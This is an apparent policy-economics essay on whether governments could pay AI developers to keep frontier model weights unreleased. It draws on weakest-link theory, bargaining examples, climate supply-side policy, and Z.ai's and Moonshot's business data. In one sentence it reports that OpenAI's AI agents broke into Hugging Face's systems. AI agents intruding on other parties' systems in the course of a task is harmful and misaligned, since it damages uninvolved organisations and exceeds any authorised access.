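# Paying states and firms not to release frontier AI model weights

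## What is a holdout, and what could be offered to one?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable AI models on computers they control and sell access to them. Other developers, including the Chinese firms Z.ai and Moonshot and the American firm Amazon, publish theirs as files that anyone may download. Many people welcome publication, but it worries many officials and researchers because a published model that is good at breaking into computer networks is permanently available to everyone. One possible response is to offer the states and firms that would publish their best models something they want more, on condition that they keep the models closed.

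These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the file and the chips to run it can use and alter the model without its developer's involvement. Publishing the weights for anyone to download is called open release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most developers release less than the common term "open source" implies. They often keep the training data and code private, so outsiders can change the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

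The alternative is hosted access, in which the model runs on its owner's or a licensed operator's computers and users send it requests through an interface (an API) that the operator can switch off. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) reports that in January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withheld their hosted models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

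### Why a release is final

A firm that hosts its model can watch for misuse, repair a safeguard once someone has found a way round it, shut out particular users and withdraw the model altogether. Open release gives up all of this permanently, the UK government's AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

One reason is that people download the file to private machines and pass it on. Nobody keeps a list of who has it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The other reason is that the safeguards are part of the file. A developer can train a model to decline harmful requests, but someone who holds the weights can often reverse that training with little effort. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it for a harmless purpose.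 Licence terms don't help much either. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

A developer that has kept its weights closed for a year can still publish them tomorrow, and publication is irreversible. Anyone who pays a developer to keep its weights closed could therefore permanently lose what they paid for at any time.

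### Why one release is enough

Suppose five developers can each train a model that finds serious flaws in hospital software. Four of them host their models, refuse requests that look like attacks and ban users who persist. The fifth publishes its model's weights. An attacker needs only one copy, so he uses the fifth model and ignores the others. The four careful developers therefore prevent almost none of the harm, though each has given up whatever it would have gained by publishing. Pollution is different, because if four of five factories stopped emitting smoke, most of the smoke would be gone.

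Economists call this a weakest-link problem, in which the least restrained participant determines the result for everyone. Restraint by all becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is about 59% with five developers (0.9⁵) and 35% with ten. Once one developer has published, the others have less reason to stay closed, since their own releases would add little harm.

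A holdout is a state or firm that can train a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached anywhere) and would release its weights while others hold back. The term implies an agreement to hold out from, but none exists. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should publish an advanced model, and observed that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous.

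Something close to the five-developer story happened in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks unaided, and gave access only to selected defenders. On August 14 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. In September *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) said that models like Mythos Preview had reached malicious users.

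They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and others place GLM-5.3 somewhat lower. But even by their account, Anthropic's restraint was useful, because defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the months it lasted. Restraint can give defenders time even if one holdout later undoes it, and how much time depends on how far behind the holdout is.

### How far published models trail the best closed ones

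The usual way to measure the lag is to find the first closed model that matched an open model's score on some test. AISI did this for hacking ability in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It treats the network attack as weaker evidence because that result rests on fewer tests. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

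Newer figures are mixed. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) puts GLM-5.3's cyber ability level with that of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the release of the weights gives early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, so the two models may be less alike than Anthropic's account implies. The gap is smaller for general ability. The research group Epoch AI measured an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*).

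*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent count, dated December 3. On a general index of ability, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights were released on November 4, and 93 days behind four weeks later.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares them across 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This is probably because developers tune their models, knowingly or not, to the tests they can see. The comparisons also leave out models that the closed laboratories have not yet released, which, as Raschka notes, may have reached the same scores earlier. Two to seven months is a fair summary of the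 gap for late 2026, with the longer figures applying to hacking. There is no steady trend across the different measures.

The lag affects whom it would make sense to pay. Amazon published its Ergo model on December 1, with a score of 323 on Raschka's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, had already been public for almost a month. Unless Ergo has a particular skill that the overall score doesn't reflect, its release gave attackers nothing new, and paying to stop it would have achieved very little. The value of a payment depends on how far the model exceeds the best weights already published and how long defenders have had to prepare for what it can do. Both change quickly. A model loses its release value as newer ones overtake it, a process called ageing, so an offer worth making in March may be pointless by September.

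### What makes an offer an inducement

An inducement is a benefit offered on condition that the recipient does not release weights. Suppose a country is offered advanced chips when its leading firm is about to publish a frontier model. If the chips arrive only while the weights stay closed, they are an inducement. If they arrive whatever the firm does, they are charity, and the firm has no new reason to withhold the weights. If the country already buys such chips and the seller threatens to stop supplying them, that is a sanction, because refusing leaves the country worse off than it was before the threat.

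Compensation for a legal ban also differs from an inducement in that the firm need not agree to it. A government can forbid its own firms to release model weights and then pay them for the loss, with a court or ministry setting the amount. A holdout can refuse an inducement, so the offer must reach its reservation price, the smallest benefit for which it would forgo release. Inducements matter most across borders because governments cannot legislate for firms in other countries.

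The line between inducements and sanctions is blurry in practice. If a country under export controls is told that they will end if its firms stop publishing weights, it may see the offer as a gift or a ransom, depending on whether it thought the controls were legitimate in the first place. An inducement can also turn into a sanction after the recipient accepts it. Dennis and colleagues warn that if a leading AI state withdraws benefits that a recipient had planned on, the recipient may end up more vulnerable than if it had never had them. Revocability is the power of the provider or its government to withdraw benefits in this way. The payer also faces moral hazard, because paying those who threaten to publish may encourage more threats.

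### The menu

Most ideas about what could be offered come from work on benefit-sharing, which means giving others part of the gains from AI. Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sort the options by whether they share the inputs to a model, the finished system, or the profits. They count training engineers and exchanging technical information as sharing inputs. For a holdout, technical cooperation is better treated as a separate kind of offer, because a provider can share safety tests or defensive tools without handing over the means to build a stronger model.

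| Kind of offer | Examples | Main difficulty as payment for closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Chips and data centres (compute), datasets, knowledge of training methods | They help the recipient build the very models whose release others fear |
| Access to systems | Guaranteed or cheaper hosted access, finished applications | The provider can withdraw it |
| Financial proceeds | Cash, a share of profits or tax revenue, equity, a global fund | The recipient still depends on foreign technology |
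| Technical cooperation | Joint safety testing, shared defensive tools, warnings of new threats | It is worth little to a holdout that doubts the danger |

The problem with offering development resources extends beyond any one recipient. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, which draws in a follower that would otherwise have stayed out of the race. They also give an encouraging precedent for technical cooperation from outside AI. The United States shares its tracking data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, because a collision would hurt everyone.

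They count open-source models as one way to share access. Open release is therefore a form of benefit-sharing, perhaps the cheapest, so anyone who pays to stop it is offering to replace one kind of shared benefit with another.

Most of the proposals they discuss do not make benefits conditional on keeping weights closed. Those meant to promote growth in poorer countries or technological self-determination are closer to charity, and conditions would partly defeat their purpose. Those with geopolitical aims usually require a state to join an international agreement, meet common safety standards or lend diplomatic support. Under one proposal, states would reduce their own AI investment in exchange for a share of the leaders' gains. The closest to a bargain over release is Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, modelled on the American "Atoms for Peace" programme for civilian nuclear technology. Members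 would commit to safe development and to keeping high-risk frontier models from spreading to non-members. Open release would break that commitment by making a model available to everyone, but the commitment covers much more than open release.

A state could meet most of these other conditions and still let its firms publish model weights. Safety standards, for example, need not forbid release. Z.ai ran its two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then released the weights. An inducement meant to keep weights unreleased would therefore have to make that an explicit condition.

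### Why many want open release to continue

Much of the resistance to such a bargain would come from people who see no problem with open models. An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines sends no data to the provider, can adapt the model to its own work, and need not worry that the provider will change or retire it. It often pays less as well. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Some safety research, including work at AISI, requires the weights. Some governments also favour open models. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed the development of open-source AI for the public, though the United States and Britain did not sign.

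The evidence of harm is also in dispute. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes his earlier argument that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little sign of the predicted damage, and that even a leak of Mythos Preview would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a catastrophe. When he returned to the question at the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by his view but said that he was nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for what is coming. A few weeks without disaster is weak evidence either way, since attackers need time to use a new tool and victims need time to notice.

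Defenders use these models too. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, turned to GLM-5.2 for help when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The critic Papadatos replied in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that attackers adapt faster; a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

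A deal with a holdout would also affect people outside it. Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarising the GovAI work, note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times. If someone pays a developer to keep the next frontier model closed, those users get no compensation unless the offer covers them as well.

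## When can a payment keep weights closed?

Take the simplest case: one developer is about to publish a model, and one government would rather it didn't. The developer has a reservation price, R. The government offers something that the developer values at V, and the developer puts the chance that the government will deliver it at q. The developer should accept if

q × V ≥ R

Suppose R is $1 billion and the developer would value the offer at $1.5 billion if it were sure the government would keep its word. (The sums in this and later worked examples are invented.) If the developer sees a 60% chance that the government will do so, the offer is worth $0.9 billion and the developer releases the weights. At 70%, the offer is worth $1.05 billion and the developer accepts. Adding $250 million to the offer at 60% would also raise its value to $1.05 billion, so a payer that is short of money may do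 better to make its promise more believable.

The condition is slightly too strict, because a developer can still publish if the payer defaults. But the model will have aged by then, and paying in instalments only partly solves this. R is also hard for an outsider to estimate. Jamison and Yu (2026) calculate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate costs, so most of what a firm would give up by keeping its weights closed is a gain it expects later.

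The payer will spend no more than the harm it expects the deal to avoid. That amount is lower if the deal might fail, because the developer could take the money and publish anyway, or someone else could publish an equally good model. If a release would cost the government $10 billion and the deal has an even chance of preventing that loss, the deal is worth at most $5 billion to the government. An offer can cost the payer more or less than the recipient thinks it is worth. A deal is possible if some offer meets the developer's condition and costs the payer less than the harm it expects to avoid.

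The range of prices between those two limits may be wide. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies an owner whose sale would harm people other than the buyer. If the harm is much larger than what any buyer would pay, the owner earns most by selling to nobody and collecting money from those a sale would have hurt. The paper's main example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union and agreed to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States gave Ukraine $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling, and Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt. Similarly, China agreed not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries, and the United States agreed to lift an embargo on satellite exports.

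Ukraine was an easier case than a holdout would be. By one estimate, maintaining a working arsenal would have cost it over $5 billion a year, so giving up the missiles saved it money. Storing a model's weights costs almost nothing, and a developer that hands them over can keep a copy.

### Three holdouts

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, could each publish a model of the same strength. Their reservation prices are $1 billion, $2 billion and $8 billion. A release by any one of them would do the payer $10 billion of harm, and further releases would add nothing. Paying A and B costs $3 billion and achieves nothing if C publishes. Paying all three costs at least $11 billion, which is more than the harm, so no deal with all three is possible even though each price alone is below $10 billion. If nobody else's interests count, that is also the right outcome, because the developers would give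 up more than the payer would gain.

If C's price were $6 billion, paying all three would cost $9 billion and a deal would be possible, with $1 billion to spare. But each developer can block the deal, so each has a reason to ask for its own price plus the spare billion. If all three do, their demands total $12 billion and the talks fail.

Paying them one at a time is worse. Once the payer has given A and B a total of $3 billion that it can't get back, C can ask for almost $10 billion, because that is what C's agreement is now worth to the payer. The payer would end up spending nearly $13 billion to avoid $10 billion of harm. If it expects this, it won't pay A. Builders who need many small plots for one site have the same problem with the last owner to sell. Governments sometimes solve it by compulsory purchase, but they can't do that to a firm in another country. The payer can write contracts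 that take effect only when all three have signed, so that it doesn't spend money on a partial deal, but any developer can still block the deal by refusing to sign.

### Paying for delay

The result changes if the most expensive holdout is also the slowest. Suppose that, at the original prices, A could publish today, B in two months and C in six. Suppose also that each month without a release saves the payer $1 billion, up to the full $10 billion, because defenders use the time to repair their systems.

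| Developers paid | Cost | Delay bought | Value to the payer | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1bn | 2 months | $2bn | +$1bn |
| B | $2bn | None | $0 | −$2bn |
| A and B | $3bn | 6 months | $6bn | +$3bn |
| A, B and C | $11bn | No release by these three | $10bn | −$1bn |

Paying A and B is the payer's best choice here, although it was a waste of money when C was ready to publish at once. The payer can still do this if C refuses to negotiate, which may be the more realistic case. A and B might accept less than their full price, since they only have to wait until C publishes, but the discount may be small because much of the value of releasing a model comes in its first months.

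All of this depends on how much a month of delay is worth. If it is worth less than $500 million, neither partial deal in the table would pay for itself. Anthropic's restraint with Mythos Preview gave defenders time, which suggests that a few months can matter a good deal, but their value is hard to estimate in dollars.

Payments probably can't keep weights closed permanently. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a country outside such an agreement that was far behind and then obtains enough chips for a frontier training run. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A payer that had signed up every current holdout could therefore face a new one within a year or two. It is better to price every such deal as a way to buy delay.

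### What the theory of weakest links adds

Economists usually assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, which tempts each person to leave the work to others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts. For example, a dyke around an island protects it only as well as its lowest stretch. Nobody will make up for a neighbour who builds too low, so people gain less from shirking, and Hirshleifer concluded that they underprovide such goods less than ordinary ones. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory and found that free-riding was lowest when only the smallest contribution counted and highest when only the largest did.

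The island example is only partly encouraging, because everyone there wants the dyke. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) examines cases where some members care much less than others. The least interested member sets the level, and the rest match it because anything more is wasted. Without side payments, an agreement that asks this member to do more will not hold. With them, even an agreement that includes everyone can hold, provided the total gains are enough to give each member at least what it would get by leaving. The three developers above do not meet this condition at their original prices, because they need $11 billion and there is only $10 billion to share.

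Caparrós and Finus assume that every member gets some benefit from the public good. A developer that believes open models make the world safer sees no benefit in closure, so the payer has to cover its entire loss. It is also uncertain exactly how capable a model must be before its release does serious damage. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment in which groups had to reach a contribution threshold they weren't sure of. The uncertainty reduced their chances most when the result depended on the smallest contribution, as it does here. Non-binding pledges helped, which is a reason to have developers announce their intentions even if nobody can enforce them.

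The same literature asks whether a rich party should give the weakest link money or help in kind, by doing some of its work. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) showed that money can leave both sides better off when they are equally efficient at the work. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) tested the question with 140 students in New Zealand, pairing a "rich" player with a "poor" one for 30 rounds. In each round the players could first make a transfer and then contribute to their own public good, and the smaller of the two totals counted for both. The researchers chose payoffs under which cash and help in kind should, in theory, work equally well. Cash did better when the rich player had 6.25 units and the poor one 3.75, but help in kind did better when the split was 8.25 to 1.75. Given a choice, rich players preferred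 to help in kind even when it wasn't in their interest.

The experiment doesn't show how to pay a holdout. Its poor player contributes little because it has little, and the aid comes with no conditions. A holdout could easily leave its weights unpublished but doesn't want to, and an unconditional gift wouldn't change that. Help in kind doesn't transfer well either, because no one can refrain from publishing on a holdout's behalf. But Caparrós and Finus note that when a rich country sends doctors to fight an epidemic in a poor one, the problem becomes more like one in which contributions add up.

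The aid models fit one case, in which a developer is willing to keep its weights closed but has such poor security that thieves could take them. Foreign engineers could help secure the weights. For a developer that wants to publish, the choice between paying in cash and paying in kind depends on how much the developer values each dollar the payer spends. Chips that it can't buy at any price may be worth several times their cost. Access to a foreign model that the supplier might cut off could be worth less than the payer spends on it.

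### Buying coal to leave it in the ground

Perhaps the closest economic argument for paying holdouts comes from climate policy. Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, considers a coalition of countries that wants less fossil fuel burned, while the remaining countries don't care. Those countries burn more coal if the coalition burns less, because the world price falls, and they mine more if the coalition mines less, because the price rises. Most estimates put the emissions added elsewhere at 5–25% of the coalition's own cuts.

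Harstad proposes that the coalition buy foreign deposits and leave them unmined, starting with those that are barely profitable. Suppose coal sells for $100 a tonne, one deposit costs $95 a tonne to mine, and burning a tonne does the coalition $30 of harm. The owner would give up the deposit for a little over $5 a tonne, so both sides gain. Once the coalition owns all such deposits, a small rise in price no longer leads other countries to mine more, so the coalition can cut its own mining without them making up the difference. Harstad proves that, under his assumptions, the world extracts the efficient amount even though some countries never join. Conservation groups have made similar bargains. In 1987 two of them paid $100,000 for $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt in exchange for the protection of nearly four million acres.

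Part of the argument carries over to AI. When leading firms keep their models closed, a holdout that publishes competes with fewer free models and probably attracts more users, much as other mines profit when the coalition closes its own. When some firms hold back, the least the others would accept to do the same may therefore rise, and it makes sense to deal with them directly.

Harstad's plan is affordable because the coalition can buy the cheapest fossil fuel deposits first. Every tonne left in the ground goes unburned, so even a small budget does some good. But one published model can supply the whole world, so paying the developers that care least about publishing achieves nothing if another that cares more is ready to publish. The payer therefore also has to meet the price of the developer that demands the most, unless that developer is far enough behind the others that the delay before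 it publishes is worth paying for.

Coal deposits are also physical, so a buyer can own and guard them. A buyer of weights can never be sure that the seller has kept no copy, so in practice it can only pay the seller to keep withholding them. Harstad suggests leasing deposits for a related reason, that a country might sell one and later nationalise it. The payer's one advantage with AI is that open release is public, so it will know at once if the developer has broken the deal, but by then it can only stop paying.

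Harstad also acknowledges that owners might search for new deposits to sell, unless the coalition pays them not to search. This is a bigger problem for AI, where developers train new models every few months and a payment for keeping one closed could help fund the next.

### Who pays?

The analysis so far has assumed that a single government pays. But keeping weights closed would protect many countries, whether or not they contributed. Suppose a release would cost each of five governments $2 billion, and the developer wants $3 billion not to release. Closure would save the five governments $10 billion in total, before the payment. None would pay $3 billion alone to avoid a $2 billion loss, and each would prefer that the others pay.

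Harstad calculates how many identical countries would choose to join his coalition. If the coalition buys no deposits, three join. If it buys deposits and has to fully compensate every outside country, including the coal users there, only two join, because joining is more expensive. If it has to compensate only the mine owners, it pays less, and under some conditions every country joins.

A later paper, *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2016), finds that a forest is more likely to be cut down when several buyers want to save it. Even a single buyer may fail to save it. If the owner were sure of being paid soon, it would leave the trees standing, and the buyer would then have no reason to pay yet. So the buyer sometimes delays, and the owner sometimes cuts the forest before any payment is made. The value of releasing model weights falls much faster than the value of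 timber, so the developer has less time to wait for an offer and the payers have less time to argue about who should make it.

An owner can overcome free-riding if it can commit in advance. In the auctions that Jehiel and colleagues designed, the seller commits beforehand to do something a party would dislike if that party refuses to take part. A developer could likewise promise to publish unless all five governments paid, which would make each payment decisive. But the governments would have to believe that it would turn down $2.4 billion from four of them because the fifth had refused. The easier solution is a single payer with enough at stake to cover the whole price. The deal would then go through even though the others would still free-ride.

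### The people who would have downloaded the model

Compensating only mine owners costs less than compensating whole countries because coal users also lose but get nothing. A deal with an AI developer has the same flaw. The developer's reservation price covers what it would gain by publishing, but leaves out most of the benefit to the hospitals, universities and small firms that would have used the model for free. A government might count its own citizens' losses, but probably not those of foreigners. The payer and the recipient can therefore both gain from a deal that makes the world as a whole poorer.

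This is the strongest efficiency objection to such payments. A deal is worthwhile overall only if the harm it avoids, including harm in countries that paid nothing, exceeds the developer's and users' combined losses. In the earlier example, paying A and B for six months left the payer $3 billion better off. If no other country benefits and users lose more than $500 million a month, the deal does more harm than good.

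Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate what users save with open models, using prices and usage from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), against $1.86 for closed ones. Open models handled about a fifth of the tokens and earned about 4% of the revenue.

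To value the open models, Nagle and Yue imagined that they had all vanished and each user had moved to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. Total spending on OpenRouter would have risen by 1.0–3.5%. Applied to a world market of about $35.1 billion in 2025, that is $350 million to $1.23 billion. The sum is fairly small because many users could have switched to cheap closed models.

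The same paper gives a much larger figure, $24.8 billion, which MIT Sloan rounds to $25 billion in its summary. Users of closed models could have saved this much in 2025 by switching to open models that were cheaper and did better on standard tests. They didn't switch, perhaps because they trusted the closed brands more or found it a nuisance to change. Users would lose this opportunity if open models disappeared, but the $24.8 billion is not money they are saving now.

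The smaller estimate may be too low. It leaves out people who run models on their own machines, models that users have adapted, and whatever researchers learn from having the weights. It also holds the prices of closed models fixed, though their owners might well charge more without competition from free models. OpenRouter has roughly 1% of the market and may not be typical of the rest. A more recent snapshot by the investor Tunguz shows open models with 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter. If everything else had stayed as it was in 2025, that share would raise the estimate to between $1.2 billion and $4.1 billion a year.

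However, these figures are for the loss of every open model at once. A deal with one holdout would remove only its newest model, and users could keep using older ones. They would lose the difference in value between the two for as long as the deal lasted. That loss might be small for a single six-month deal, but it would grow if payers kept renewing such deals while closed models improved, because the best free model would fall further behind.

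A payer could make up for some of the loss by offering users a closed model of similar quality at the price of an open one. The cost of the deal should include that subsidy. The subsidy still wouldn't help people who need to keep their data on their own computers or alter the model themselves.

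## What does a firm gain by publishing its weights?

A developer that publishes its weights can't charge for the file, so any money it earns from them comes indirectly. Publishing may bring customers to the firm's own hosting, win over companies that won't send it their data, and attract recruits and free improvements from outsiders. It can also undercut rivals' prices or help sell chips and cloud computing. A few of these gains appear in company accounts, but outsiders have to guess at the rest.

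Z.ai is a useful case because it has tried both keeping its weights closed and publishing them, and it has released financial accounts since it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In 2024 it kept its best model closed. Zixuan Li, its product director, explained why it started publishing weights in an interview with the podcast ChinaTalk, republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*. In January 2025 another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, published the weights of its R1 model and became famous. Li said Z.ai realised that a firm could give a model away and still sell services around it, which he compared to making a cake bigger before taking a bite.

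### Selling access to a free model

Z.ai earns money by selling hosted access to its models, by use or by subscription, and by installing models on customers' own machines (on-premise deployment). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs such as computing. The table draws on Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, issued under Z.ai's former company name, and on Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The latest on-premise margin comes from the Chinese business site Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026).

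| Z.ai | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted revenue | RMB 48m | RMB 190m | RMB 825m |
| Hosted gross margin | 3.3% | 18.9% | 24.6% |
| On-premise revenue | RMB 264m | RMB 534m | RMB 129m |
| On-premise gross margin | 66.0% | 48.8% | 37.9% |

By August 2026, Z.ai's hosted revenue had reached an annual rate of $1.6 billion (August's revenue multiplied by 12). Giving away the weights hasn't stopped Z.ai from selling access, but it is harder to tell whether doing so caused the growth. Z.ai attributes the growth mainly to models that can handle longer and more valuable tasks, especially in coding. Its average price for hosted access doubled in 2026, which would be surprising if customers saw the free copy as a close substitute.

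Z.ai's published model competes with its paid services. Li said customers often ask why they should pay for hosting when they could run the model themselves, so Z.ai has to offer faster responses and extra tools. The harm to its on-premise business may be greater. Revenue from that business doubled in 2025, the year Z.ai published its flagship model's weights, but its margin has fallen steadily since 2024 and its revenue was down by a fifth in the first half of 2026. Z.ai says it chose to scale this business back, but a customer that can download the model has little reason to pay much for a licence.

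Comparing a firm's hosted sales before and after it publishes a model's weights can help separate the effect of publication from the effect of having a good model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 allows a rough comparison. Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, 2026, and uploaded the weights on July 27 (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). By July 20, before outsiders could download the model, Moonshot had stopped taking new subscriptions because it couldn't keep up with demand (Hsiao, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly eyes IPO after Kimi K3 success*). Moonshot's promise to publish may have attracted some of those customers, since a business takes less risk with a model that it can later move to its own machines. But the episode suggests that much of the demand was for the model itself.

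K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few users could run it themselves. Most have to pay somebody to host it, and Moonshot risks losing them to other hosts by publishing the weights.

### Customers who won't use the firm's own service

According to Li, American companies generally won't use a Chinese firm's API because they want their data to stay in the United States. If the weights are public, they can use the model through an American host such as Fireworks. Z.ai may earn nothing directly from this, but it becomes better known in a valuable market. In late 2025 the United States provided about half of Z.ai's overseas revenue, although India had more users.

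Moonshot wants a share of what those hosts earn. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that Moonshot was negotiating revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Tencent Technology put the share it sought at 30%. Such agreements could help a government that wants the weights kept closed. If Amazon can run a Kimi model for American customers under contract, Moonshot doesn't need to publish the weights to reach them. Helping to arrange these contracts might cost a payer much less than replacing the lost sales with cash. However, every additional host is another place from which someone could steal the weights.

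This kind of trust is worth the profit from customers who would use the model on a host they trust but not on the developer's own service. That profit can be small even for a very popular model. Li said that Chinese companies that insist on using their own chips usually ask for DeepSeek's models, and that any contractor can install them. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* cites an estimate that DeepSeek earned about RMB 475 million, or $71 million, in the first seven months of 2026. Z.ai's hosted business made nearly twice that in August alone.

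### Publicity, recruits and outside help

Fame abroad also helps Z.ai at home. Li said that Chinese companies consider a developer's global reputation when choosing a model, and that the Chinese technology press closely follows what prominent Americans say about AI. In 2025 Z.ai signed up more than 242,000 paying developers for its coding subscription. One could value this publicity by estimating how much it would cost to attract that many through advertising.

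The gain in recruitment is harder to price. Li said that large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba can pay more than start-ups, so start-ups need people who have other reasons to join. Many of Z.ai's researchers are still doctoral students, and he said they see its GLM models as their greatest achievement. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) also reports that open release helps researchers gain credibility with their peers. A firm could estimate this gain from the extra salary it would have to offer the same people to do closed work. But some of the credit comes from technical papers, which a firm can publish without releasing the weights.

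The main gain from publishing weights is outside work that the firm incorporates into its next model, which is worth what the same work would have cost in-house. Z.ai told investors that open-source distribution is a precondition for getting feedback from real tasks. This is only partly convincing, because people who run the model privately send nothing back unless they choose to, whereas hosted use can give the developer a record of what succeeded and failed.

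Counts of altered models are a poor measure of what a firm gains by publishing its weights. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that by August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of models from the French firm Mistral. By then Meta had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep its future "superintelligence" models closed, so whatever it gained from those 140,000 versions wasn't enough to ensure that it would keep publishing its weights. The attention a firm gets doesn't closely follow the counts or the quality of its models. Li complained in October 2025 that Mistral was far better known than Z.ai, yet Mistral's best open model ranked slightly below Z.ai's on a popular leaderboard that December.

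### Chips, cloud and rivals' prices

A firm can profit from a free model if it sells a complement, which is a product people need in order to use the model. Alibaba is China's largest cloud provider, and Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that Singapore's decision to build its national language model on Qwen may bring Alibaba cloud customers across Southeast Asia. Li told the newsletter AI Proem that Alibaba and ByteDance have cloud services to sell, while Z.ai has to make the model itself the product. Researchers could measure the gain by tracing how much new cloud customers spend after they first try the free model.

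Amazon, the developer of Ergo, also rents out computers, and it earns rent when customers run Ergo on them. But those customers could rent the same computers to run Kimi, so Amazon might lose little by keeping Ergo closed.

Nvidia is a special case because its chips can run almost anyone's model. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter hosted by Nvidia, argues that open models create competition among chips, clouds and applications as well as among developers. The signatories include the chipmaker AMD, Amazon and the hosting firms CoreWeave and Together AI, all of which could sell more if good models were free. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they keep their own best models closed. A chip seller that gains from each release could support a developer that is willing to publish, and anyone paying developers to withhold their weights might then have to outbid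 the chip seller.

Pushing down rivals' prices is probably the weakest motive for a small developer. A good free model makes it harder for closed firms to charge high prices, but this benefits every buyer, and the developer gains only if some of those buyers become its customers. The motive is stronger for a company like Meta, which once described open source as a way to "control our own destiny". If Meta would otherwise have to buy models from its competitors, lower prices save it money. One could measure the effect by comparing what closed firms charge for similar models before and after a strong open release.

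### What the closed models reveal

Alibaba has opened most of the Qwen family but kept Qwen3-Max closed to sell access. No government paid it to do so, which suggests that revenue from hosting the model was worth more to it than publication. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports that Alibaba's technical team wanted to release everything, while its managers cared more about API revenue. The choice can also differ between models. Tencent Technology reported that in August 2026 Alibaba opened a Qwen 3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

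ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and, according to Li, dominates the sale of hosted access in China. OpenAI released an open model, GPT-OSS, in August 2025, two days before its stronger closed model, GPT-5. Firms like these would keep the weights of their best model closed anyway, so their reservation price for it is zero or less and a payment would achieve nothing.

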